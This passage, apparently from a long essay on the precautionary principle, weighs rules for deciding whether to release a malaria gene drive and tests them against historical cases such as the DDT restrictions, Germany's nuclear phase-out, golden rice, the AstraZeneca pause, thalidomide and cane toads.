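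A probability threshold for ignoring risks makes no difference if the worst disaster would kill 100 million people, since the expected-death calculation already accepts any risk below 3.2%. It matters if the official counts future generations. Suppose there is a 1 in a billion chance that the drive would end humanity and that 10¹⁶ future people would otherwise live. The expected loss is 10 million lives, more than the 3.17 million saved, so without a threshold the official should refuse to release the drive. Buffon's threshold is high enough that the official would ignore the risk and release it, while under Monton's the risk still counts and the official would refuse. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, and no argument establishes where between them the threshold should be.

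The rule also fails when a risk is split into parts. If a government released the drive in 1,000 separate places, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, every release would fall below Buffon's threshold, but together they would carry a risk of about 1%. The risk of malaria can be split in the same way. About 440,000 of the roughly 210 million African children under five die of it each year, so a given child's chance of dying of it today is about 6 in a million. An official who ignored that risk for each child would ignore about 1,200 deaths a day.

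Defenders can reply that officials should apply the threshold to the whole programme and to the total number of deaths, which answers both examples. But officials must then decide what belongs to a programme. If it includes every risk that a government will ever take, the total is never small enough to ignore. If it includes only the current decision, a developer can pass the test by asking for permission in small pieces. A sharp threshold also produces strange jumps in the number of deaths counted. At Buffon's figure, a disaster that would kill 100 million people counts as about 10,000 expected deaths if its probability is just above the line, and as none if it is just below.

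### When tiny probabilities decide everything

People adopt thresholds to avoid fanaticism. A theory is fanatical if, for any certain good, it prefers some tiny chance of a vastly greater one. In Bostrom's 2009 illustration, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. Whenever Pascal says that the promise is almost certainly false, the mugger offers more, until the expected reward exceeds the value of the wallet. A society that strictly followed expected value could face the same problem with threats, because anyone could stop any policy by describing a large enough catastrophe, however implausible.

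Avoiding fanaticism is hard without accepting something else that seems wrong. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 people seems better than saving 1,000 for certain, and a slightly smaller chance of saving 100,000 seems better still. If each step multiplies the number of lives by ten and cuts the probability by 1% of its value, the chance falls below 1 in 10 billion after about 2,300 steps. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that someone who prefers the certain 1,000 to this last gamble must either refuse one of the small steps, however large the increase in lives, or deny that a chain of improvements ends in something better than its starting point. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson thinks these alternatives are worse than fanaticism and accepts the gamble.

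One way to reject a step in the mugger's argument is to hold that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point more lives add almost nothing. This blocks the argument, but it also makes the last billion deaths in a catastrophe matter less than the first, the same pattern that leads people to undervalue large death tolls. Every known answer has a drawback of this kind.

For gene drives, a more practical reply is that tiny probabilities exist on both sides. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, then the mere possibility that the precaution would cause a catastrophe is enough to forbid it. With 10¹⁶ future people at stake, a 3 in 10 billion chance that the drive would end humanity cancels the benefit of saving 3.17 million people. But if each person saved had one chance in 10¹⁶ of preventing human extinction,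 together they would have a 3 in 10 billion chance of saving humanity, which would offset the drive's risk. This second possibility is no more far-fetched than the first, and a pessimist could add a third, that one of the people saved causes human extinction.

No one has evidence that favors any of these possibilities over the others, so an official has no reason to let any of them decide the matter. This reply does not apply to every small probability. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from craters and telescope surveys, and they have no equally good reason to think that tracking asteroids causes strikes. Asteroid strikes have a known mechanism with a measured rate, which the extinction-by-mosquito story lacks.

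### What each rule implies for malaria

The table applies the rules to a drive that would avert 3.17 million deaths in ten years. Except where it mentions extinction, it assumes a disaster that would kill 100 million people.

| Rule | Verdict on releasing the drive | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every death | Release if *p* is below 3.2% | The estimate of *p* |
| Rio Declaration | No verdict, but a government may restrict the drive before proof of harm | Whether a ban is cost-effective once the deaths it allows count as a cost |
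| Burden of proof on the developer | Refuse | That a ban needs no proof of safety |
| Maximin | Refuse | That officials may disregard the odds and the benefit |
| Gardiner's conditions | Worst-case reasoning does not apply | That preventing malaria deaths is a large gain |
| Steel's proportionality | Refuse only with good evidence of a threat well beyond malaria's own toll | How good the evidence must be |
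| Sunstein's rule for irreversible harm | Release in stages, and wait only while waiting is worth its cost | How much regulators would learn each year |
| Ruin argument of Taleb and colleagues | Refuse if the drive could destroy humanity or the living world, and otherwise weigh costs and benefits | Whether that possibility is real |
| Buchak's theory with *r*(*P*) = *P*² | Release if *p* is below 1.6% | How much extra weight bad outcomes deserve |
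| Ignoring risks below 1 in 10,000 | Release if *p* is below that, however bad the disaster | Which risks count as a single risk |
| Expected value with 10¹⁶ future people | Refuse if extinction is more than 3 in 10 billion likely | That an official can trust such small probabilities |

Several of the rules would lead to a different verdict on a more limited drive. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that keep a mistake local, and some developers are designing drives that lose their ability to spread after a limited number of generations. Suppose such a drive averted only 10% of malaria deaths for three years, or 190,000 deaths, but its worst case was 1 million deaths instead of 100 million. It would save far fewer people than the full drive, but its break-even probability would be 19%, about six times as high. A government would also learn from it before deciding on anything larger,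 and the people harmed by a mistake would live mostly in the country that chose to take the risk.

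## What followed when governments chose

Governments have made choices like the one about gene drives many times, and researchers have estimated how many people died as a result. Every estimate compares what happened with a model of what would have happened if the government had chosen differently, and most of the disputes are about the model.

### DDT and malaria

DDT is a cheap insecticide that kills mosquitoes resting on the walls of houses, and after 1945 it helped rid Europe and North America of malaria. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the biologist Rachel Carson warned that it was poisoning birds, and other critics feared that it caused cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned DDT in 1972, when malaria was still killing enormous numbers of people in poor countries. Bate's *How Precaution Kills* argues that the ban "condemned millions to death in malarial countries". Bate was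 on the board of Africa Fighting Malaria, a group that campaigned for DDT.

The ban was much narrower than his claim implies. It ended nearly all use on American crops but allowed use against disease, and American manufacturers kept exporting DDT for about another decade. The 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants also exempts malaria control. Bate acknowledges this but argues that listing DDT in a treaty discouraged companies from making it and aid agencies from paying for it. That is plausible, and he cites American pressure on Bolivia to stop using DDT, but he does not estimate the resulting deaths.

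His own chronology also weakens his case. He writes that the worldwide eradication campaign had failed by the mid-1960s because of complacency, poor training and a lack of political will. It had never fully reached Africa, where most victims lived. Sri Lanka stopped spraying in 1964, after cases had fallen to 17 a year, because officials believed they had won. By 1969, before the American ban, it had more than half a million cases.

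India is a useful test because it never gave up DDT. Bate credits DDT with cutting malaria cases there from about 75 million in 1951 to 50,000 in 1961 and says this success has lasted, but India recorded more than 6 million cases in 1976, while it was still spraying. Mosquitoes in many areas had become resistant, partly because farmers sprayed DDT on fields, exposing larvae in the water to low doses year after year. In 1981 Georganne Chapin and Robert Wasserstrom linked malaria's return in India and Central America to pesticide use on crops such as cotton. If they were right, a ban on farm use protected DDT's effectiveness against malaria. Bate replies that DDT also repels mosquitoes, so it still has some effect in houses after they become resistant.

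His best case is South Africa, which stopped using DDT in 1996, under environmental pressure by his account, and switched to pyrethroid insecticides. Mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids spread, and by 2000 malaria cases had risen by 1,000%. Recorded deaths passed 400 that year. The government brought back DDT, and cases fell steeply, but it also replaced a malaria drug that had stopped working, so the fall can't all be attributed to DDT. South Africa's experience supports the claim that giving up an effective tool can kill hundreds of people a year in one country, but not the claim of a worldwide toll in the millions.

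The fears about DDT were also better founded than Bate allows. DDT thins the eggshells of birds of prey, whose numbers recovered after the bans, and in 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. But the amounts sprayed inside houses are tiny compared with those once used on farms, and in 2006 the WHO endorsed indoor spraying with DDT. Banning farm use but allowing indoor spraying from the start would have given up very little.

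Bate makes a similar claim about Peru, where cholera killed thousands of people in 1991. He says the government had cut back on chlorine in drinking water partly because chlorine's by-products cause cancer in rats. Joel Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant investigated in 2005 and found no evidence of any such decision. They blamed bad sanitation and a water supply that had never been properly treated.

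### Nuclear power after Fukushima

Germany had 17 working reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Some 250,000 people protested in the following weeks. The government shut eight reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022, although the last three ran until April 2023. People feared a reactor accident and leaks from stored waste. Coal and gas plants would have to replace some of the lost electricity, and their smoke was already known to cause deaths.

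Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the first ten closures caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year between 2011 and 2017. They trained a program on hourly records to predict each plant's electricity output under given prices, weather and demand, then ran it with and without the closures. Nuclear output was 53 terawatt-hours a year lower with the closures, and hard coal made up more than half of the difference. To estimate the deaths, they multiplied each plant's extra emissions by published estimates of the deaths caused per tonne.

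As a check, they measured how pollution at nearby monitoring stations rose when plants produced more, and counted only people living within 20 km. This method put the damage from early deaths at $4.3 billion a year, about half the main method's $8.7 billion. At their value of $7.9 million per life, that is roughly 540 deaths a year.

A study of all German coal plants suggests that both figures may be too high. *Environmental Burden of Disease due to Emissions* (Liebig-Gonglach, Neunhäuserer and colleagues, 2023) estimated that Germans lost about 14,300 years of life to fine particles from these plants in 2015. In *The Unintended Consequences*, Winters breaks down the deaths in the phase-out model by fuel. The closures account for 24% of the deaths from hard coal and 4% of those from lignite, or brown coal. Applying those shares to the life-years lost gives about 1,800 a year, or around 180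 deaths if each victim lost ten years. Part of the gap is probably due to deaths from German smoke in other countries, which Liebig-Gonglach and colleagues did not count.

Each estimate implies how deadly a meltdown would have to be for the closures to have saved lives. At the historical rate of five meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, ten German reactors would have had a meltdown every 290 years on average.

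| Estimate of deaths from the closures | Deaths a year | Deaths per meltdown at which the closures break even |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from each plant | 1,100 | 320,000 |
| Pollution monitors within 20 km | 540 | 160,000 |
| Rescaled from the study of coal plants | 180 | 52,000 |

Radiation scientists' estimates of the eventual death toll from Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far, mostly range from about 4,000 to 60,000. By either of the first two estimates of deaths from the closures, the closures caused far more deaths than they could be expected to prevent. By the third they probably still did, but someone more pessimistic about radiation could disagree.

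Meltdowns also do enormous damage without killing many people. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. One such accident every 290 years would cost an average of $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion a year. They first put the cost of the phase-out far higher, at $12.2 billion a year, but lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion in the version published in 2022. The closures cost more than the accidents they would prevent at either end of that range, but only slightly more at the lower end if a German accident would cost as much as the highest estimate for Fukushima.

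Critics mainly dispute what Germany would have done if its reactors had kept running. In the phase-out model, renewable output is the same with or without the closures. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the closures greatly accelerated investment in renewables, and that the charge of higher emissions is therefore invalid. Ramana and Delumeau (2020), writing on the website of an Indian anti-nuclear campaign, call it misleading to link the phase-out to coal. If the closures did bring forward wind and solar power, the model overstates the deaths the closures caused. But Germany could have subsidised renewables and kept its reactors, and the new wind farms would then have replaced coal.

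Later data suggest that the harm faded. *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a weighted average of European countries that kept nuclear power and whose emissions had followed Germany's before the closures. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the average's for some years, but the gap narrowed from 2017 and had vanished by 2023. Carbon dioxide is only a rough guide to deaths, because coal smoke is much deadlier than gas fumes for the same amount of carbon. Still, the narrowing gap is a good reason not to multiply 1,100 by the number of years since 2011.

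Estimates of the total vary widely as a result. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) gives 5,800 avoidable deaths, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives about 24,000. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato calculated in 2019 that Germany and Japan together could have prevented 28,000 deaths by 2017 if they had cut coal instead of nuclear power. Their figure compares the closures with the best available policy rather than with leaving things as they were, so it is not directly comparable with the other two.

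The phase-out remained popular, with 81% of Germans in favour in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people find the danger of an accident vivid but can't easily trace a death from heart disease to a particular power station.

Japan stopped all its reactors within about fourteen months of the Fukushima accident and burned imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect on health by comparing regions on equally cold days before and after the shutdowns. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. In 21 large cities, with 28% of Japan's population, the researchers attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices. If the rest of the country responded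 in the same way, the national total was about 4,500.

They compared this with the accident itself, which killed nobody through acute radiation sickness but about 1,200 people through the evacuation, many of them elderly. Their estimate doesn't include deaths from the extra smoke, so the full toll of the shutdowns was probably higher. The estimate also assumes that nothing else made winters deadlier in the regions with large price rises. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka examined the government's energy-saving campaigns and found that deaths increased mainly on extremely hot days, when people used less air conditioning. Both results could be right, but whether researchers attribute deaths to prices or to campaigns can depend on which differences between regions they use.

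Japan also faced a greater accident risk than Germany because of its earthquakes and tsunamis. Regulators had good reason to inspect every reactor after Fukushima. It is harder to justify keeping almost all of them shut for years, particularly those on safer sites.

### Golden rice

Vitamin A deficiency weakens children's resistance to infection and can blind them. Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated that it contributed to about 106,000 deaths of young children in poorer countries in 2013. In 2000, researchers announced golden rice, with added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Opponents feared that the new genes would spread to other rice, that eating the grain might do unforeseen harm, and that approval would open the way for other modified crops.

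India has never approved golden rice. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, defended their earlier estimate that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay. If the entire loss came from the deaths of small children who would each have lived another 60 years, that would be about 23,000 deaths. The real number would be smaller, because some of the loss is from blindness and illness.

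Their method resembles calculating the implied weight of a refusal. They modelled a government that can wait for more information before making an irreversible decision, and calculated that waiting made sense only if the drawbacks of golden rice seemed to amount to at least $199 million a year. They interpret the figure as a measure of the opponents' power. But the model attributes the whole delay to the government's choice, so it would also count anything else that held up the rice as a perceived cost.

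Technical problems delayed golden rice. The version announced in 2000 contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Indian breeders then crossed one of the richer lines with a popular local rice and got pale, stunted plants, because the added genes had been inserted into a gene the plant needs for growth. They published this in 2017, after breeders elsewhere had already turned to another line. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in Asia, have argued that golden rice was not ready and that activists got the blame. Supporters answer that strict rules made each round of breeding and testing slower and more expensive. If both are right, caution accounts for only part of the 1.4 million life-years lost.

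The benefit to India is also uncertain. In early trials, vitamin A capsules cut deaths among young children by almost a quarter. In a much larger trial of a million children in northern India, published in 2013, they reduced deaths by only 4%, which could have been chance. Critics doubted that all the children had received their capsules. But if the large trial was right, even a perfect golden rice would have saved few Indian lives. Wesseler and Zilberman nevertheless maintain that "misguided regulations" caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years.

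The Philippines went further, approving golden rice as food in 2019 and for planting in 2021. Farmers harvested the first large crop in 2022. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit after a petition by Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others. The judges relied on the precautionary principle because they saw no scientific consensus that the crop was safe. The agencies that had developed and approved the rice contested the ruling, but the ruling ended the world's only commercial planting.

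Nobody has a sound estimate of the deaths that followed. Vitamin A deficiency among small Filipino children had fallen from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without golden rice, largely because of capsules and fortified food, so the rice could have prevented fewer deaths than the known toll might suggest. It could still have prevented some, because the rate later stopped falling. The ruling also removed the best chance of estimating how many, because researchers can't study a crop's effect on health while nobody eats it.

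### Pausing a Covid-19 vaccine

In March 2021 doctors in several countries reported unusual blood clots in people who had just received AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same four days later. The European Medicines Agency concluded on 18 March that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. France and Italy, where Covid-19 was killing roughly 600 people a day between them, resumed vaccinations with it the next day.

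Davide Faranda and colleagues roughly estimated the effects of the interruption in France and Italy. They used a simple model with random variation, in which susceptible people become infected and then recover or die, and vaccination removes people from the susceptible group. Each unprotected person can infect others, so a few lost days of vaccination lead to more deaths later. They found that the extra Covid-19 deaths greatly exceeded the deaths from clots, even under their worst assumptions about how common and deadly the clots were. These are order-of-magnitude estimates from a model rather than counts of actual deaths, and clinics that caught up quickly would have reduced the loss.

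The vaccine did turn out to cause the clots. Norwegian doctors found five cases among about 130,000 vaccinated people, and three of the patients died. By the end of March, British regulators had recorded 19 deaths after 20 million doses, about one per million. The risk was highest relative to the benefit for young people, whom Covid-19 rarely kills. Statisticians at Cambridge calculated that, when few people were infected, for every 100,000 people in their twenties the vaccine would prevent 0.8 intensive-care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clots.

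A short pause prevents clots only if regulators use the time to learn who should get a different vaccine. Otherwise, the same people receive the same vaccine a few days later. France restricted AstraZeneca to people aged 55 and over when it resumed, and Germany and Italy later set the limit at 60. But Britain kept vaccinating while it investigated and still reached an age limit on 7 April, so regulators probably didn't need a pause to get the information. The case for a pause was strongest for young health workers, who were receiving the vaccine in several countries, and weakest for people in their seventies.

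Officials who paused the AstraZeneca vaccine often said that doing so would preserve public trust, but in YouGov polls trust fell in the short run. Between February and late March, the share of people who thought the vaccine unsafe rose by 15 percentage points in Germany, 18 in France and 27 in both Italy and Spain. It barely changed in Britain. Reports of clots would have frightened people even without the pauses, so the polls can't isolate the effect of the pauses, though the British heard many of the same reports.

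Denmark is the best evidence on the other side. It abandoned the vaccine entirely in April, explained why, and still vaccinated more of its people than most of Europe by the end of the year. Danes trusted their health authorities unusually highly before the pandemic, which may explain both facts. In an experiment by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues in Denmark and the United States, frank statements about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but kept their trust in the health authorities from falling. However, officials can be open about a vaccine's drawbacks without suspending it.

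### Thalidomide and cane toads

Thalidomide is the case defenders of caution cite most often. A West German company began selling it in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied for permission to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the FDA, repeatedly asked for better evidence of safety. She was concerned about British reports of nerve damage, and later about possible effects on unborn children. In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug with severe deformities, and it was withdrawn in Germany.

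About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with damaged limbs or organs, and many died. At least 17 were American, mostly because the company had given doctors millions of tablets as trial samples. West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, had several thousand. At the German rate, the United States would have had more than 10,000. Other governments had approved the same drug, so people can estimate with some confidence how much harm Kelsey's caution prevented.

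The delay did almost no harm. Other sedatives were available, and thalidomide was not preventing any deaths, so *a* and *D* in the break-even formula were both practically zero, and any real suspicion justified waiting. The same caution can do more harm when the drug treats a fatal disease. In 1962 Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. Other researchers think that drug discovery was slowing anyway, as it was in Europe. Settling the dispute would again require knowing what would have happened otherwise, in this case how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and nobody can observe that.

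Australian officials failed to take precautions when doing so would have been easy. Beetle larvae were damaging Queensland's sugar cane, and in 1935 government entomologists imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released their offspring. Nobody had tested whether the toads would eat the beetles in the field, and the toads ate very few of them. A retired entomologist, Walter Froggatt, warned that the toads might become a great pest. The federal health authorities stopped further releases, but the government lifted the ban in 1936 after pressure from Queensland.

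The toads are poisonous at every stage of life, and probably more than 200 million now live across northern and eastern Australia. Northern quolls, which are small marsupial predators, have almost disappeared from some places within a few years of the toads' arrival, and large lizards have declined severely. Biologists have not recorded any extinctions caused by the toads, and some predators have learned to avoid them. The toads have killed very few people, but no one has found a way to remove them from the mainland in ninety years.

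This is the historical case most relevant to gene drives, because the toads also spread by themselves beyond the area and purpose for which officials released them. A gene drive, however, affects a single species and its close relatives, and its developers have studied its effects for years, whereas the toads' importers spent months. The toads also weren't released to prevent known deaths. The only expected benefit was more sugar, so a small chance of lasting damage to wildlife should have been enough to stop the release.

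Ten years earlier, Queensland had released another foreign animal with much better results. The caterpillars of a South American moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, destroyed prickly pear cactus over an area larger than Britain within about a decade, and farmers could use the land again. Entomologists had tested the moth on other plants beforehand. But people later released it in the Caribbean, and it reached Florida in 1989 and now attacks native cacti in the United States.

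### Selection by outcome

One can argue for caution by citing thalidomide and cane toads, or against it by citing South Africa's malaria epidemic and Germany's coal smoke. People remember these cases because of how they ended, so we can't use them to estimate how often caution is right.

The bias is strongest in books written to teach a lesson. The European Environment Agency has published two volumes called *Late lessons from early warnings*, and it says most of their cases are "false negatives", in which governments ignored a warning that proved correct. Bate's collection contains only cases in which he thinks caution did harm. Neither the agency nor Bate reports how many warnings there were in all.

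One kind of error is also easier to see than the other. Suppose that scientists raise alarms about 1,000 technologies, that 50 of these are dangerous, and that governments ban half of the dangerous ones and half of the safe ones. The 25 dangerous technologies still in use cause visible disasters. No one finds out that the 475 banned safe technologies were safe, because no one uses them. A historian would find 25 correct warnings that governments ignored and hardly any false alarms that they acted on, although 95% of the alarms were false.

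Successful caution is just as hard to see. Kelsey became famous because other countries had allowed thalidomide to be sold. If every government had refused it, nobody would have learned that it caused deformities in babies, and economists might now count it among the useful drugs that regulators kept from patients.

There are too few cases to detect a small risk, and a single disaster is weak evidence that such decisions are usually reckless. None of the cases involved a feared harm anywhere near 100 million deaths, the scale that makes the gene-drive decision difficult.

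Historical cases are more useful for the narrower purpose of showing where estimates go wrong. In the DDT and golden rice disputes, critics of caution overestimated *a* because they assumed that the remedy would have worked everywhere and been ready on time. The German and Japanese governments gave little attention to what would replace their reactors. The officials who released cane toads never checked whether the benefit existed.

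### Four false alarms out of 88

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested this claim. They defined a regulatory false positive as, roughly, a rule against a risk that turned out not to exist or to be minor. They then searched the literature on science policy and found 88 alleged cases, of which only four met the definition.

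Irish Environment lists the four genuine false alarms as the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, the irradiation of food, and Southern leaf corn blight, a maize disease. In about a third of the 88 cases, the evidence pointed to a real risk. In the rest, either scientists still don't know whether there is a risk or the critics had described the case badly. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, conclude that the fear of false positives is "misplaced" and no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. They found that the four false alarms had mainly economic costs.

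Swine flu was an exception, because the precaution itself killed people. After a soldier died at an army base in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, and a few dozen people died. The government was guarding against a speculative systemic risk by acting, so precaution should not be equated with restraint.

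The finding is useful against critics who cite long lists of false alarms without checking them, but much weaker as an estimate of how often precaution goes wrong. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but objected that it used "questionable criteria" to label highly uncertain risks as real, even where nobody had shown any harm. Treating suspected risks as real until someone disproves them would leave few alarms to classify as false.

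The share of false alarms depends heavily on the unresolved cases. Of the 88, about 30 were real risks and 4 were false alarms, which leaves about 54 unresolved. If half of those eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 31, or 35% of the total. If all of them did, the share would be 66%. Neither the study nor its critics can establish how many were harmless.

Regulation often prevents people from learning whether a feared risk was real. Researchers could clear saccharin because Americans kept eating it after Congress stopped the FDA from banning it in 1977, and because later work showed that it caused cancer in rats through a process that doesn't occur in people. Scientists knew the swine flu alarm was false once the winter had passed without a pandemic. A product that regulators keep off the market altogether produces no such evidence. If India never grows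 golden rice, that case could remain unresolved.

The 88 cases also come from complaints about regulation, so they are not a representative sample. Writers complain about famous or expensive rules, and many useless restrictions may never have attracted a complaint. The count leaves out how much was at stake in each case. The saccharin alarm led mostly to warning labels, while a mistaken ban on a gene drive that worked as well as supporters hope would fail to prevent 3.17 million deaths. Precaution could be right in 87 of the 88 cases and still do more harm than good if the other case were a ban like that.
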